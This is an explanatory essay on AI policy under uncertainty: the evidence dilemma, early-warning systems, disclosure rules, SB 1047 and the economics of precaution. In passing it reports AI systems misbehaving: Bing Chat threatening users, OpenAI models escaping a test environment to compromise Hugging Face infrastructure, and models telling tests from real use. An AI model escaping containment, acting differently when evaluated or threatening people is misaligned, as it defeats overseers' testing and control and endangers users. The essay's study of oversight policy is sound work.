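# Early-warning systems for AI risk and the evidence dilemma facing policymakers

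## What the evidence dilemma is and what an early-warning system does

Policymakers face the evidence dilemma when a technology may cause severe harm but nobody can yet say with confidence how likely or how bad that harm would be. They can act on limited evidence, which may be wrong, or wait for strong evidence, which may come too late. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) describes the problem under this name. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, a scientific assessment that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. A second edition came out in February 2026. The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can do a wide variety of tasks, and recommends no policies.

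An early-warning system is one way to make the choice easier. It monitors signs of a coming harm, assesses them, passes the warning on and has a response ready. Disaster agencies run such systems for floods, storms and tsunamis, and companies and governments are now trying to build them for AI.

### How the two editions state the dilemma

In the 2025 edition, the dilemma comes from the speed of change. Capabilities can improve suddenly, and the risks that depend on them can grow suddenly too. Bengio's example is students cheating with general-purpose AI, a risk that went from negligible to widespread within a year. A government that waited for solid data on such a risk would get it only after the harm had occurred. The edition ran into the same problem. It stopped taking in evidence on 5 December 2024, and before it appeared in January 2025, OpenAI shared early results from its model o3,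 including a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that Bengio had until recently thought out of reach.

On this account, acting early may mean adopting measures that turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting may leave society unprepared or make mitigation impossible. While the evidence is incomplete, decision-makers cannot be sure whether a risk is still ahead or has already arrived.

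Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, attribute the dilemma more to slow evidence than to leaps in capability. Evidence about AI risks, they write, is slow to emerge and difficult to assess, so the dilemma would arise even if capabilities rose smoothly. They also warn that policymakers who act too soon may entrench interventions that do not work or that do harm. This is a more serious problem than adopting unnecessary measures, because an entrenched measure has offices and budgets behind it and is harder to drop.

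A warning system may not detect a leap until very late, so the remedy is to measure often and prepare the response beforehand. When evidence emerges slowly, measuring more often does not help much, because the system already produces data that nobody knows how to interpret.

In 2025 Bengio wrote that the early-warning systems and risk management frameworks that companies and governments had begun to develop "may reduce this dilemma". Some trigger specific safeguards when new evidence of a risk appears, and others call for a developer to show that a model is safe before releasing it. During 2025, twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do when they appear. But in 2026 Bengio and colleagues still found only limited evidence on how well AI risk management works in practice, so it remains uncertain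 whether these measures reduce the dilemma.

### Why the evidence lags

Part of the reason is that a model's performance on tests before release does not reliably predict what it does in use, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the evaluation gap. They cite a study in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or offering unsafe medical advice. Yet they scored about as well on benchmarks (standardized tests) as more reliable models did, so the scores alone would not have revealed the problem. Evidence of that kind of harm has to come from deployment, after people have started using the model.

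AI companies hold other evidence internally. Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems arose during development and how the model performed on internal evaluations. They disclose only some of this, sometimes for legitimate reasons such as security or intellectual property. The leading companies also have internal systems more capable than the ones they offer to the public, so outside researchers study the weaker ones. Outsiders can't easily rebuild a model to check a developer's claims, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. If costs keep growing at the recent rate of about 3.5 times a year, the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

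Major legislation also typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement, while the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month. Although this delays the response and not the evidence, it makes the evidence problem worse because legislators need warning earlier, when the evidence is weakest. The delay can also leave a rule based on the wrong quantity. Some current rules set a developer's risk management obligations according to how much computing power was used to train its model. Developers have since found that they can make a finished model more capable by giving it more computing power while it works on an answer, which a training threshold does not count.

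Bengio and colleagues expect developers' incentives to cause problems even when evidence is available. A developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one, and many of the harms would fall on third parties.

### Risk, uncertainty and Collingridge's dilemma

*How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) distinguishes risk from uncertainty. Analysts assess a risk by the likelihood of an event and the severity of its impacts. There is uncertainty when they cannot reliably estimate one or both. In the paper's cybersecurity example, we may know that advanced AI can assist with certain cyber tasks but be unable to estimate how much it will raise the frequency or severity of attacks across an economy. A laboratory can establish what a model does, but the effect on an economy also depends on how attackers and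 defenders use it.

AEI's *Regulating artificial intelligence in a world of uncertainty* takes the distinction further. It argues that risk management does not suit generative AI, because such systems tend to adapt continuously and vary without limit, and that regulators therefore need a different kind of framework. This seems too strong, because risk managers also use scenario planning, expert consultation and threat modelling, which do not require a reliable probability. Bengio and colleagues give examples of all three in AI. The argument does hold against any policy that needs a precise estimate before it can start.

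The problem is older than the debate over AI. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described a "dilemma of control". Early in a technology's life, people can still control it, but they do not know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes him on what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, attributes the slowness to groups that by then have an interest in the technology's continuing.

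Collingridge's dilemma is similar to the evidence dilemma, but the two differ in what happens to policymakers who act late. In Collingridge's version they understand the technology but have lost control of it, while in the AI report they may find that the harm has already happened. AI can produce both situations. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numerical values it learned in training, nobody can recall them, so much of the control over that model ends at release.

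Advocates of early regulation often invoke the Collingridge dilemma. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), a blog post critical of such advocacy, cites John Frank Weaver's 2014 call to regulate technologies such as AI "early and often". It also cites the bioethicist Wendell Wallach and treats his case for "upstream" governance as a restatement of the dilemma. But the full dilemma offers little support for early regulation, since half of it is that early regulators do not yet know what they should be regulating.

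Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless. Genus and Stirling list his remedies, which include keeping several technical options open, choosing paths that people can correct later, and making a technology's performance less sensitive to error. *Social Control of Technological Risks* tests the dilemma against about forty years of environmental and safety regulation, mostly American, and finds the tension real but less disabling than its starkest versions suggest. Regulators did well where a new technology caused harm through a familiar mechanism, such as a pollutant that chemists already understood. They also did well with civil aviation and nuclear power, where technically competent organizations built precaution into equipment and routine. They had more trouble with diffuse, expansive and weakly defined capabilities, a description that fits general-purpose AI. But AI shares one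 helpful feature with nuclear power, which is that a small number of organizations build the most capable systems.

*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) identifies three assumptions behind the dilemma, concerning time, knowledge and power. An early-warning system addresses the first two by trying to provide knowledge earlier, while the technology is still easy to control.

### The four parts of an early-warning system

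UNDRR's *Early warning system* (2017), a glossary entry from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, lists four elements:

- knowledge of the risk, from systematic data collection and assessment;
- detection, monitoring, analysis and forecasting of the hazard;
- communication, by an official source, of warnings that are timely, accurate and actionable;
- preparedness at all levels to respond.

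A failure in one of them, or poor coordination between them, can bring down the whole system.

A recent tsunami shows the chain working. In July 2025 a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off Kamchatka, in the Russian Far East. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center sent its first threat messages within ten minutes, according to allAfrica's *From Japan to Rwanda, Early Warnings Are Saving Lives* (2026). Japan evacuated about 1.9 million people, and in the Galápagos islands more than 2,300 people left high-risk areas hours before waves of about 1.3 metres arrived. By contrast, when glacial floods hit Nepal in August 2026, communities downstream got little or no notice and more than 1,000 people died, as ABC Color's *La mortalidad en los países con sistemas de alerta temprana por desastres* (2026) reported.

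A 2026 UN study found disaster mortality 6.1 times lower in countries with substantial to comprehensive warning systems than in those with limited to moderate ones. Europa Press' *El 70% de los países tiene sistemas de alerta temprana* (2026) describes this as a strong correlation. The difference can't all be attributed to the warnings, because countries that can afford good warning systems can often afford stronger buildings and better hospitals too.

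One AI risk can illustrate all four parts: the possibility that a model helps a novice make a biological weapon.

Analysts build knowledge of the risk through threat modelling. They map the steps that could lead to the harm and mark those where an AI model would make a difference.

**Monitoring.** Before release, testers check whether the model can supply expert-level laboratory instructions.

**Communication.** The developer reports the results to a government body or publishes them in a system card, which describes how the developer trained and evaluated the system.

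**Readiness to respond** means that the developer has safeguards prepared in case the tests come out badly. Bengio and colleagues record that in 2025, for example, several companies released new models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

The comparison with natural disasters is imperfect. Unlike seismologists, AI companies often create the hazard themselves. They also run many of the tests and decide how much to publish. But a developer can hold a model back, so a warning that comes early enough may prevent the event itself, whereas a tsunami warning can only help people get out of the way.

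### Indicators, thresholds and errors

An indicator is an observable measure or event that someone takes as a sign that a risk is rising or has arrived, such as a score on a biology evaluation or a confirmed report of an AI-assisted cyberattack. A threshold is the level of the indicator at which a response is warranted, and a threshold trigger is a rule that requires someone to take a stated action when the indicator reaches that level. ABC Color reports that the Colombian Red Cross did something similar in June 2026, when it activated an early action protocol for drought at the first signs of El Niño, before conditions became critical.

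Lead time runs from a usable warning to the harm. In the Galápagos it was a matter of hours, which was enough because the response was to walk uphill. Decision lag runs from the first available sign to a response in force. If the warning comes with the first sign, the response arrives in time only when

lead time > decision lag.

Suppose a risk grows from negligible to widespread in one year, as cheating did, and a law takes three years. Even if a warning came on the first day of that growth, the law would arrive two years after the risk had become widespread. Either the indicator has to detect something that precedes the risk, or the response has to be faster than a law.

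A warning system can give a false alarm, which is a warning with no harm behind it, or miss a harm entirely. Lowering the threshold for a warning means fewer missed harms but more false alarms, and only a better indicator reduces both. With AI, these errors can be hard to count afterwards. If no novice ever builds a weapon with the models of 2025, that alone won't show whether the additional safeguards worked or the danger was never there.

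### Five answers to the dilemma

Policymakers can respond to the dilemma in five main ways, which they can combine. They can wait for firmer evidence before restricting anything, or require developers to produce evidence of safety before a release. They can take precautions, restricting a plausible and severe risk before it is proven and accepting that some of the restrictions will be mistakes. They can decide on the response in advance, so that a specified capability or event triggers a specific safeguard or a halt. They can track trends continuously, estimating an indicator's current level, how fast it is changing and when it may reach a level of concern, and adjust policy as the estimates change. Or they can build resilience by reducing society's vulnerabilities, limiting how far a harm can spread, and keeping the capacity to adapt as knowledge improves. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé recommend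 turning to resilience when nobody can predict probabilities well.

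## Waiting for evidence, or requiring developers to produce it

In September 2024, California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on large AI models. It would have required developers, and the companies that supply them with computing power, to put safeguards in place against catastrophic harm. It would also have set up a Board of Frontier Models to oversee development.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to the bill's selection of models by the cost and amount of computing used to develop them. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might turn out just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". A large model would also face strict standards even when people used it for the most basic functions. He would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

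But Newsom also wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", and that California might have to act alone if Congress did not. He wanted evidence about where the technology is heading, and such evidence can exist before the technology has hurt anyone.

Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, criticized the veto in a press release from the California State Senate. He complained that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He said that some of the leading minds in AI had helped write the bill, and that the veto left developers with no binding restrictions from American policymakers, only unenforceable voluntary commitments.

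### The case for a high standard of evidence

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, goes further than Newsom. In *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium* (2025), he asked Congress to block certain new federal and state AI rules for a limited time. The pause would give small firms and open-source developers "breathing space" and give policymakers time to find out which problems need rules, by "testing predictions and policies before advancing new rules".

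His main evidence that early rules tend to be the wrong ones is the internet. In the 1990s Congress did not try to solve every hypothetical problem in advance, and by 2022 the digital economy made up 10 percent of American GDP. This is one technology in one country, and nobody knows how the digital economy would have grown under other rules. The example also provides little evidence about catastrophic risk, because legislators were not worried about that when they left online commerce alone.

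The argument about small developers is more solid, because compliance has fixed costs that a large company can spread over far more revenue. Adam Thierer quoted the remark that "paperwork favors the powerful" in his testimony to a House subcommittee, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025). State legislators had introduced more than 900 AI bills by the end of March 2025, against 743 in all of 2024, and many of the bills defined "artificial intelligence" differently. In R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026), Thierer predicted that this patchwork would "significantly burden smaller application providers". Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, made a similar point on a panel covered in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), saying that some services may leave states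 where compliance is too hard.

These arguments are much stronger against broad state rules on things like hiring software than against a bill like SB 1047. A small company can't afford to train a leading model, so a rule for developers of such models affects it only indirectly.

Another worry is that early rules are hard to remove. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026), the lawyer Andy Jung applies this to preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state ones: "the longer you wait, the harder it gets". *Fifty Legislatures, One Machine*, by the newsletter writer lockestep1776, recounts how Colorado's legislature passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed it twice and replaced it in May 2026, by votes of 34 to 1 and 57 to 6, before it took effect. So repeal is possible, but this one came after xAI had sued and the Justice Department had joined the case,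 and laws are easiest to drop before they take effect.

Pauses on regulation can also persist. Thierer cites two earlier moratoriums as models. Congress passed the one on internet taxes in 1998 and made it permanent in 2016. The one on rules for commercial human spaceflight dates from 2004 and runs until 2028.

### The administration's statements in 2026

The Trump administration opposes new restraints on AI, though not always for reasons related to evidence. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for developers to slow down. Two days later, President Trump replied that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a 'Hoax'*. He added that restrictions would help China. In November, he told Asia-Pacific leaders that the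 United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI but that "we have to watch it", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026).

People can check the claim about existing powers by asking which law covers which risk. The economist Tyler Cowen gives the claim some support in Marginal Revolution's *What the recent dust-up means for AI regulation* (2026), where he describes an "off the books" form of regulation in which the major AI companies keep national security officials informed of their progress. If he is right, the government is already collecting evidence, but the public can't see it.

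Trump also called the fear of catastrophe a "HOAX", which is different from holding AI policy to a high standard of evidence. Someone who holds policy to a high standard should be able to say what evidence would meet it, and calling the fear a hoax sets no such standard.

Vice President Vance had a better argument. He found it odd that so many leading AI companies were begging the government to regulate them, and said it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails* takes him to mean that large firms want terms that favour them over competitors. On that reading, Vance shares Thierer's worry about small developers but also attributes a motive to the large firms.

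### Why the evidence depends on who has to look

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) give the main reply to these arguments. They agree that policymakers need evidence, but argue that setting a very high standard for it makes it harder to get, and that industries have used the demand for evidence to delay regulation.

The paper takes its historical examples from tobacco and fossil fuels. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of climate change "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". The paper prints both statements beside a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed SB 1047, and readers have to guess which is which. It also quotes S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who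 had helped run the company's campaign of delay and later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

The similarity between the quotations is weaker evidence than it seems, because calls for more evidence would sound the same if the risk were imaginary, and the paper uses only cases in which the risk was real. Tobacco is also an awkward comparison because the US Surgeon General had already linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964. The industry was disputing existing evidence, whereas much of the evidence on catastrophic AI risks does not exist yet.

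The other half of the argument is stronger, since it doesn't depend on anyone's bad faith. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a web assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Casper and colleagues note that companies even have a reason not to write dangers down, because an opposing lawyer may later find what they wrote. They cite legal advice that warns engineers about this.

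Some harms are also hard to measure, and some have no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it, and those successes contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings. A lack of reported harm is evidence against a risk only if somebody would have noticed and reported the harm.

Casper and colleagues therefore distinguish two types of rule. **Substantive regulation** limits what developers may do with their systems, and **process regulation** limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They argue that poor understanding of a risk can be a fair reason to postpone a ban, but is a reason to require the label now.

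This answers part of Newsom's objection. Computing power is a crude proxy for danger, and a ban based on it could do real damage. If crossing the threshold only requires a developer to register a model, a mistake leads to some unnecessary paperwork. But a dangerous small model would still fall below the threshold, so his worry about false security stands.

### The 15 evidence-seeking goals

Casper and colleagues propose 15 goals for regulators. All of them concern process, and none requires agreement on which AI risk matters most.

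- **Institutions.** Governments set up AI governance institutes to research risks and evaluate systems.
- **Documentation.** Nine goals fall here. Developers register frontier systems, including those they keep in-house, and document each system's intended behaviour and scale. They assess the risks themselves, have an independent party do so too, and report their plans for reducing those risks. They also monitor use after release and document their security measures, computing resources and shutdown procedures.
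- **Accountability.** Regulators see the documents in full and the public sees a redacted version. Courts may compare a defendant's documentation with that of other developers.
- **Other practices.** Developers label AI-generated content and report serious incidents, and the law protects whistleblowers.

The paper also compares seven jurisdictions as they stood in February 2025. Adding up its ratings gives the following totals.

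| Jurisdiction | Goals met | Partly met | Only proposed, in full or part | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

Canada, the UK and the US each had a governance institute but none of the other items on the list. No jurisdiction let courts compare developers' documents. The US entry is now out of date because California and New York have since passed their own reporting requirements.

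The ratings also don't capture how well an institution works, including whether it is independent. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre were reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

### California's programme

When Newsom issued his veto, he announced that he would work with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others on a "science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models (Axios, *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, 2024). The group published its findings in June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025).

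Five contributors to the California report, including Li, had also signed a 2024 article that Casper and colleagues criticize. The signatories called for strong evidence before any "highly committal" policy. Casper and colleagues called the article's recommendations unworkably vague and complained that five of its seventeen authors, again including Li, had not disclosed ties to industry. A note was later added to the article saying that some authors had unlisted affiliations. Yet the California report takes a position close to that of Casper and colleagues and recommends policies that generate evidence.

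It reaches this position partly by widening what counts as evidence. Besides observed harms, Bommasani and colleagues accept modelling, simulation, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and historical comparison, so policymakers don't have to wait for casualties before acting. They also argue that the concern about entrenchment applies to inaction, since leaving a technology's design to its developers is itself an early choice with long-lasting effects.

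The programme has four main parts:

- **Disclosure.** Developers publish information on how they acquire data, what safety and security practices they follow, how they test before release and what effects their models have afterwards.
- **Outside testing.** Third parties evaluate the models, with a "safe harbor" that shields them from legal trouble for doing so.
- **Whistleblower protection.** Employees can report problems without retaliation.
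- **Adverse event reporting.** A system collects reports of harm after release, so that agencies can respond and legislators can see where the law has gaps.

Bommasani and colleagues call the approach "trust but verify". They accept that the thresholds used to decide whom a rule covers are imperfect, and they want regulators to be able to change the metric as well as the cutoff value. They take no position on any particular bill.

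Some people who dislike AI regulation support parts of this programme. Thierer told Congress that new federal transparency requirements could be worth considering, and that a federal centre should oversee the safety of frontier models. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, has proposed that AI companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who speak up. Colorado kept disclosure and recordkeeping requirements when it gutted its law. Under a White House accord, companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). That accord is voluntary, however, and much of the remaining dispute is about whether developers may refuse such measures.

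### What disclosure can reveal before harm

Disclosure works best when the danger comes from a capability that testers can elicit before release, such as hacking or giving detailed help with a biological weapon. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities. Companies with early access warned that it could undermine the security of critical American infrastructure, and officials showed interest in restrictions. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) write in *The Next Mythos Moments* that by July, after pushback from figures aligned with Silicon Valley, the administration still seemed to be struggling to write a policy. They expect later risks to be harder to handle ad hoc. Even when disclosure produces a warning in time, as early access did here, officials still have to decide how to respond.

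Incident reports can also warn of more serious incidents to come. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the public and to European regulators, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The harm was real but small compared with what the same behaviour might do in a hospital network or a power grid.

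Such a report can also mislead. Klonick (2026) argued in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that self-serving hype about the breach was steering regulators toward the wrong fixes. That is a good reason to have outsiders check a developer's account of its own accident.

Disclosure will catch many problems too late or not at all. A developer can disclose only what it has found, so if its tests miss a dangerous ability, the published report will look reassuring. Tests before release also miss harms that appear only in use, like the errors of the warm-sounding chatbots. Late evidence may be good enough if such a harm builds slowly and people can undo it, but not if the harm is sudden and permanent. No national rule reaches a developer who is abroad, below the threshold or hiding the project.

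Requiring developers to produce evidence narrows the dilemma, but policymakers still have to choose between precaution and waiting when a risk gives no visible sign beforehand.

### What each side leaves out of the costs

Opponents of disclosure rules say the rules are more burdensome than they appear. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration "practically negligible", which seems right for registration alone. They add that large developers have already promised to do many of the other things on their list. But process rules are not always light. The list also includes risk assessments, which Colorado's legislators had made mandatory but then removed along with the stricter parts of their law.

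The burden also depends on what the government can do with the information. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) attacks a Senate bill that would make developers give the Energy Department details of their frontier models before deployment. By Reason's account, the department could then nationalize the technology if it judged certain disasters likely enough. A developer facing that prospect has good reason to reveal as little as it can. Casper and colleagues answer the general fear of a slippery slope by arguing that stricter rules would follow only if the evidence persuaded policymakers. That argument is less convincing here because the bill would grant the power to nationalize from the start.

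Advocates of waiting say fairly little about the harms it might allow, but they do put figures on what restrictions could jeopardize. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), which attacks a proposed pause on advanced AI, cites a projected $10.3 trillion of investment in AI between 2025 and 2032. Thierer says that targeted sectoral rules and existing legal remedies would cover harms in the meantime. That is plausible for fraud or discrimination, where a court can order compensation, but it is hard to see what a court could do about an engineered pandemic.

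The length of the wait also matters. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against freezing state AI laws for ten years, according to Excélsior's *Trump afirma que EU se opone a "cualquier forma de regulación estricta"*. A later federal proposal would override state laws for three years, and Fiefia objects even to that because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Thierer's plan for a learning period has a more basic gap, because it gives policymakers and experts time to study AI but puts no new duty on developers to show them anything.

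## Acting before the evidence is conclusive

Supporters of precaution argue that some harms from AI cannot be undone, so they expect the mistakes of acting early to do far less damage than acting too late.

The precautionary principle gives this idea a legal form. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) describes the principle as supporting intervention before a harm has fully materialized or anyone has conclusively established the risk. Often the principle also makes a much stronger demand, that people who want to carry on a risky activity first prove it is safe. A government that doesn't require conclusive evidence can still weigh costs against benefits, but a developer who has to prove safety might never release anything, because nobody yet knows how to prove that a general-purpose model is safe.

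### Costs that multiply and costs that add up

Kolt and colleagues base their argument on complexity theory, the study of systems whose many parts interact in ways that make the whole hard to predict. They find several features of such systems in AI. Abilities can appear suddenly as models grow. Models train on text that other models wrote, so errors can build up across generations. Because many products use the same underlying model, a single flaw can appear in all of them. If AI systems are connected to power or water networks, a failure in one place may set off failures elsewhere.

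In these conditions, the costs of delay are "often multiplicative", while the costs of early intervention are "often linear and additive". Suppose the damage from a fault doubles every month, and a guardrail against it has a fixed monthly cost. Six months of the guardrail costs six times as much as one month, but six months of delay multiplies the damage by 64.

Kolt and colleagues' main analogy is a pandemic. Lockdowns and border closures work best at the start, when health officials know least. A strong measure can therefore become harder to justify as the evidence improves, because it no longer works. They conclude that regulators may have to act on incomplete information, for example by tightening safety standards when interim results from adversarial testing show a dangerous capability. They also criticize the EU's AI Act for defining systemic risk by its "actual or reasonably foreseeable"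 effects, which leaves out most of the cascades they worry about.

This argument applies better to some AI risks than to others. A hacking agent might copy itself from one network to another, as viruses do between hosts, but a chatbot's bad medical advice doesn't copy itself. Kolt and colleagues accept that AI in closed settings probably poses less severe risks, and some of their key examples, such as a faulty stock-trading tool, are hypothetical. The harm from acting early can also compound. If a restriction delays a tool that speeds up medical research, later discoveries that build on that research are delayed too. The argument supports early action against harms that spread quickly, but it doesn't justify a general presumption against new AI.

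### When acting now beats waiting

Suppose a harm is real with probability p and would cause a loss L. A protective measure costs C. It prevents a share e1 of the loss if policymakers adopt it now, and a smaller share e2 if they adopt it later.

If they never act, they can expect to lose p·L. If they act now, they pay C and can still expect to lose whatever the measure doesn't prevent, so the total is C + p·L·(1 − e1). Acting now beats doing nothing when

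p·L·e1 > C.

But policymakers can also wait. Suppose that waiting would reveal for certain whether the harm is real. They would then pay for the measure only if they needed it, and their expected cost would be p·(C + L·(1 − e2)). Acting now beats waiting when

p·L·(e1 − e2) > C·(1 − p).

The left side is the extra loss policymakers can expect to prevent by acting early, and the right side is what they can expect to waste on a harm that isn't real.

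The table uses a probability of 5 percent, a loss of 100, a measure that costs 2, and an e1 of 0.5. It gives the expected total cost of each choice, first for a harm that late action can still limit fairly well and then for one it can hardly limit.

| Choice | Expected cost if e2 = 0.4 | Expected cost if e2 = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Act now | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Wait, then act if the harm is real | 3.1 | 4.6 |

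Acting now is better than doing nothing in both columns. When e2 is 0.4, however, acting early prevents an extra loss of only 0.5 and wastes an expected 1.9, so waiting is better. When e2 is 0.1, acting early prevents an extra loss of 2.0 and wastes the same 1.9, so acting now is slightly better. The two options are equal when e2 is 0.12. A measure that is worth its cost may therefore still be worth postponing, unless delay would remove most of its effect.

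Real evidence is rarely conclusive, which makes waiting less attractive. Suppose that waiting produces a warning in only a share d of the cases where the harm is real, and a false alarm in a share f of the cases where it isn't. If policymakers act later only when they get a warning, acting now beats waiting when

p·L·(e1 − d·e2) > C·(1 − p·d − (1 − p)·f).

In the first column, which assumes no false alarms, waiting is still better, by 1.95 to 1.5, if the evidence would catch half of the real harms. If it would catch only a quarter of them, acting now is better, by 2.0 to 1.975. With false alarms in a tenth of the harmless cases, acting now is better once d, the share of real harms caught, falls below about 0.36. There is some reason to fear that d is low for AI. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish between tests and real use, so testers could miss dangerous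 capabilities.

The choice also depends on whether policymakers can reverse the measure. If they can lift it once they learn that the harm isn't real, and so recover a share r of its cost, the right side of the earlier condition shrinks to C·(1 − p)·(1 − r). In the first column, acting now would then be the better choice if they could recover about three quarters of the cost. An entrenched measure has an r close to zero, so the worry about entrenchment is a serious argument for waiting.

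### Which numbers people dispute

People who disagree about AI policy often disagree about these inputs. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that AI progress between now and 2030 slows or levels off, continues at its current rate, or speeds up dramatically, and p may differ greatly between those cases. In the second column, changing p from 5 percent to 4 would make waiting the better choice, and nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe that precisely.

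The loss L causes a different problem, because anyone who counts human extinction as a possible outcome can make L so large that almost any measure looks worthwhile at almost any probability. The rule is then little help in rejecting bad measures, and the argument has to be about how much each measure would reduce the danger.

The cost of acting early depends on the measure, since halting development costs far more than registering a model. How well early action works depends on how many developers and countries take part, because restricting one company may just let another build the same system first. How well later action works depends on how the harm spreads. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published.

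### What the historical cases can show

Much of the historical evidence for acting early comes from the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, two volumes of case studies from 2001 and 2013. The first covers 14 cases in which authorities failed to act on early warnings. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, the consequences ranged from hundreds of thousands of deaths from mesothelioma, a cancer caused by inhaling asbestos, to the collapse of fisheries in Canada, California and Scotland. By contrast, action from 1987 on ozone-depleting CFCs avoided 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts, according to slides on the second volume from CHE (2013), an environmental health network.

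The agency chose the cases, and every one in the first volume was a missed warning, so the volume can't show how often early warnings turn out to be right. The editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable. They also told the authors to judge past decisions by the standards of the time, and the agency had the second volume's cases peer-reviewed. Both steps may make the accounts fairer, but neither corrects for the selection of cases.

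For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, went looking for the missing examples. They searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 alleged false alarms. They accepted a case only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 percent or more, that the risk was not there. Four cases qualified:

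- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture decided on extra corn planting because it expected a crop blight to return.
- In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came.
- In 1977 the United States required warning labels on saccharin, an artificial sweetener.
- US regulators were reluctant to allow food irradiation, which kills pathogens.

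About a third of the 88 cases were real risks, and in another third the science was unsettled. The rest were alarms that no regulator had acted on, cases where critics had considered only one of several dangers, or cases where removing one risk would have created another.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is "misplaced" and should not stop governments from taking warranted precautions. But four out of 88 is not a false alarm rate, because the 88 are complaints they found, not a sample of the precautionary rules governments adopted. Some of the unsettled cases may also turn out to be false alarms.

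In a critique on the Cambridge Network website, the Scientific Alliance called Hansen and Tickner's definition of a false alarm too narrow and accused the European Environment Agency of pursuing a political agenda. Its criticism of the definition is fair. Hansen and Tickner exclude the scare over the MMR (measles, mumps and rubella) vaccine because no regulator acted on it, but British parents did, and fewer children were vaccinated. A false alarm about AI could do damage in the same way without any new law.

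Counting false alarms afterwards is also a poor way to judge precaution. In the table's second column, acting now is the right choice even though there is no harm to prevent in 95 cases out of 100, so most of these correct decisions would look like mistakes in retrospect.

The swine flu case shows how hard the choice can be. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain that resembled the 1918 influenza, and one died. New strains had always led to major epidemics. One member of the government's advisory committee suggested making the vaccine but stockpiling it until a clearer signal emerged. According to some experts, the director of the Center for Disease Control discussed the idea with a few members during a break and rejected it because distribution would take too long. In 1957, only about a quarter of the vaccine doses had reached patients before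 the massive outbreaks began. In terms of the rule, these officials thought e2 was too low.

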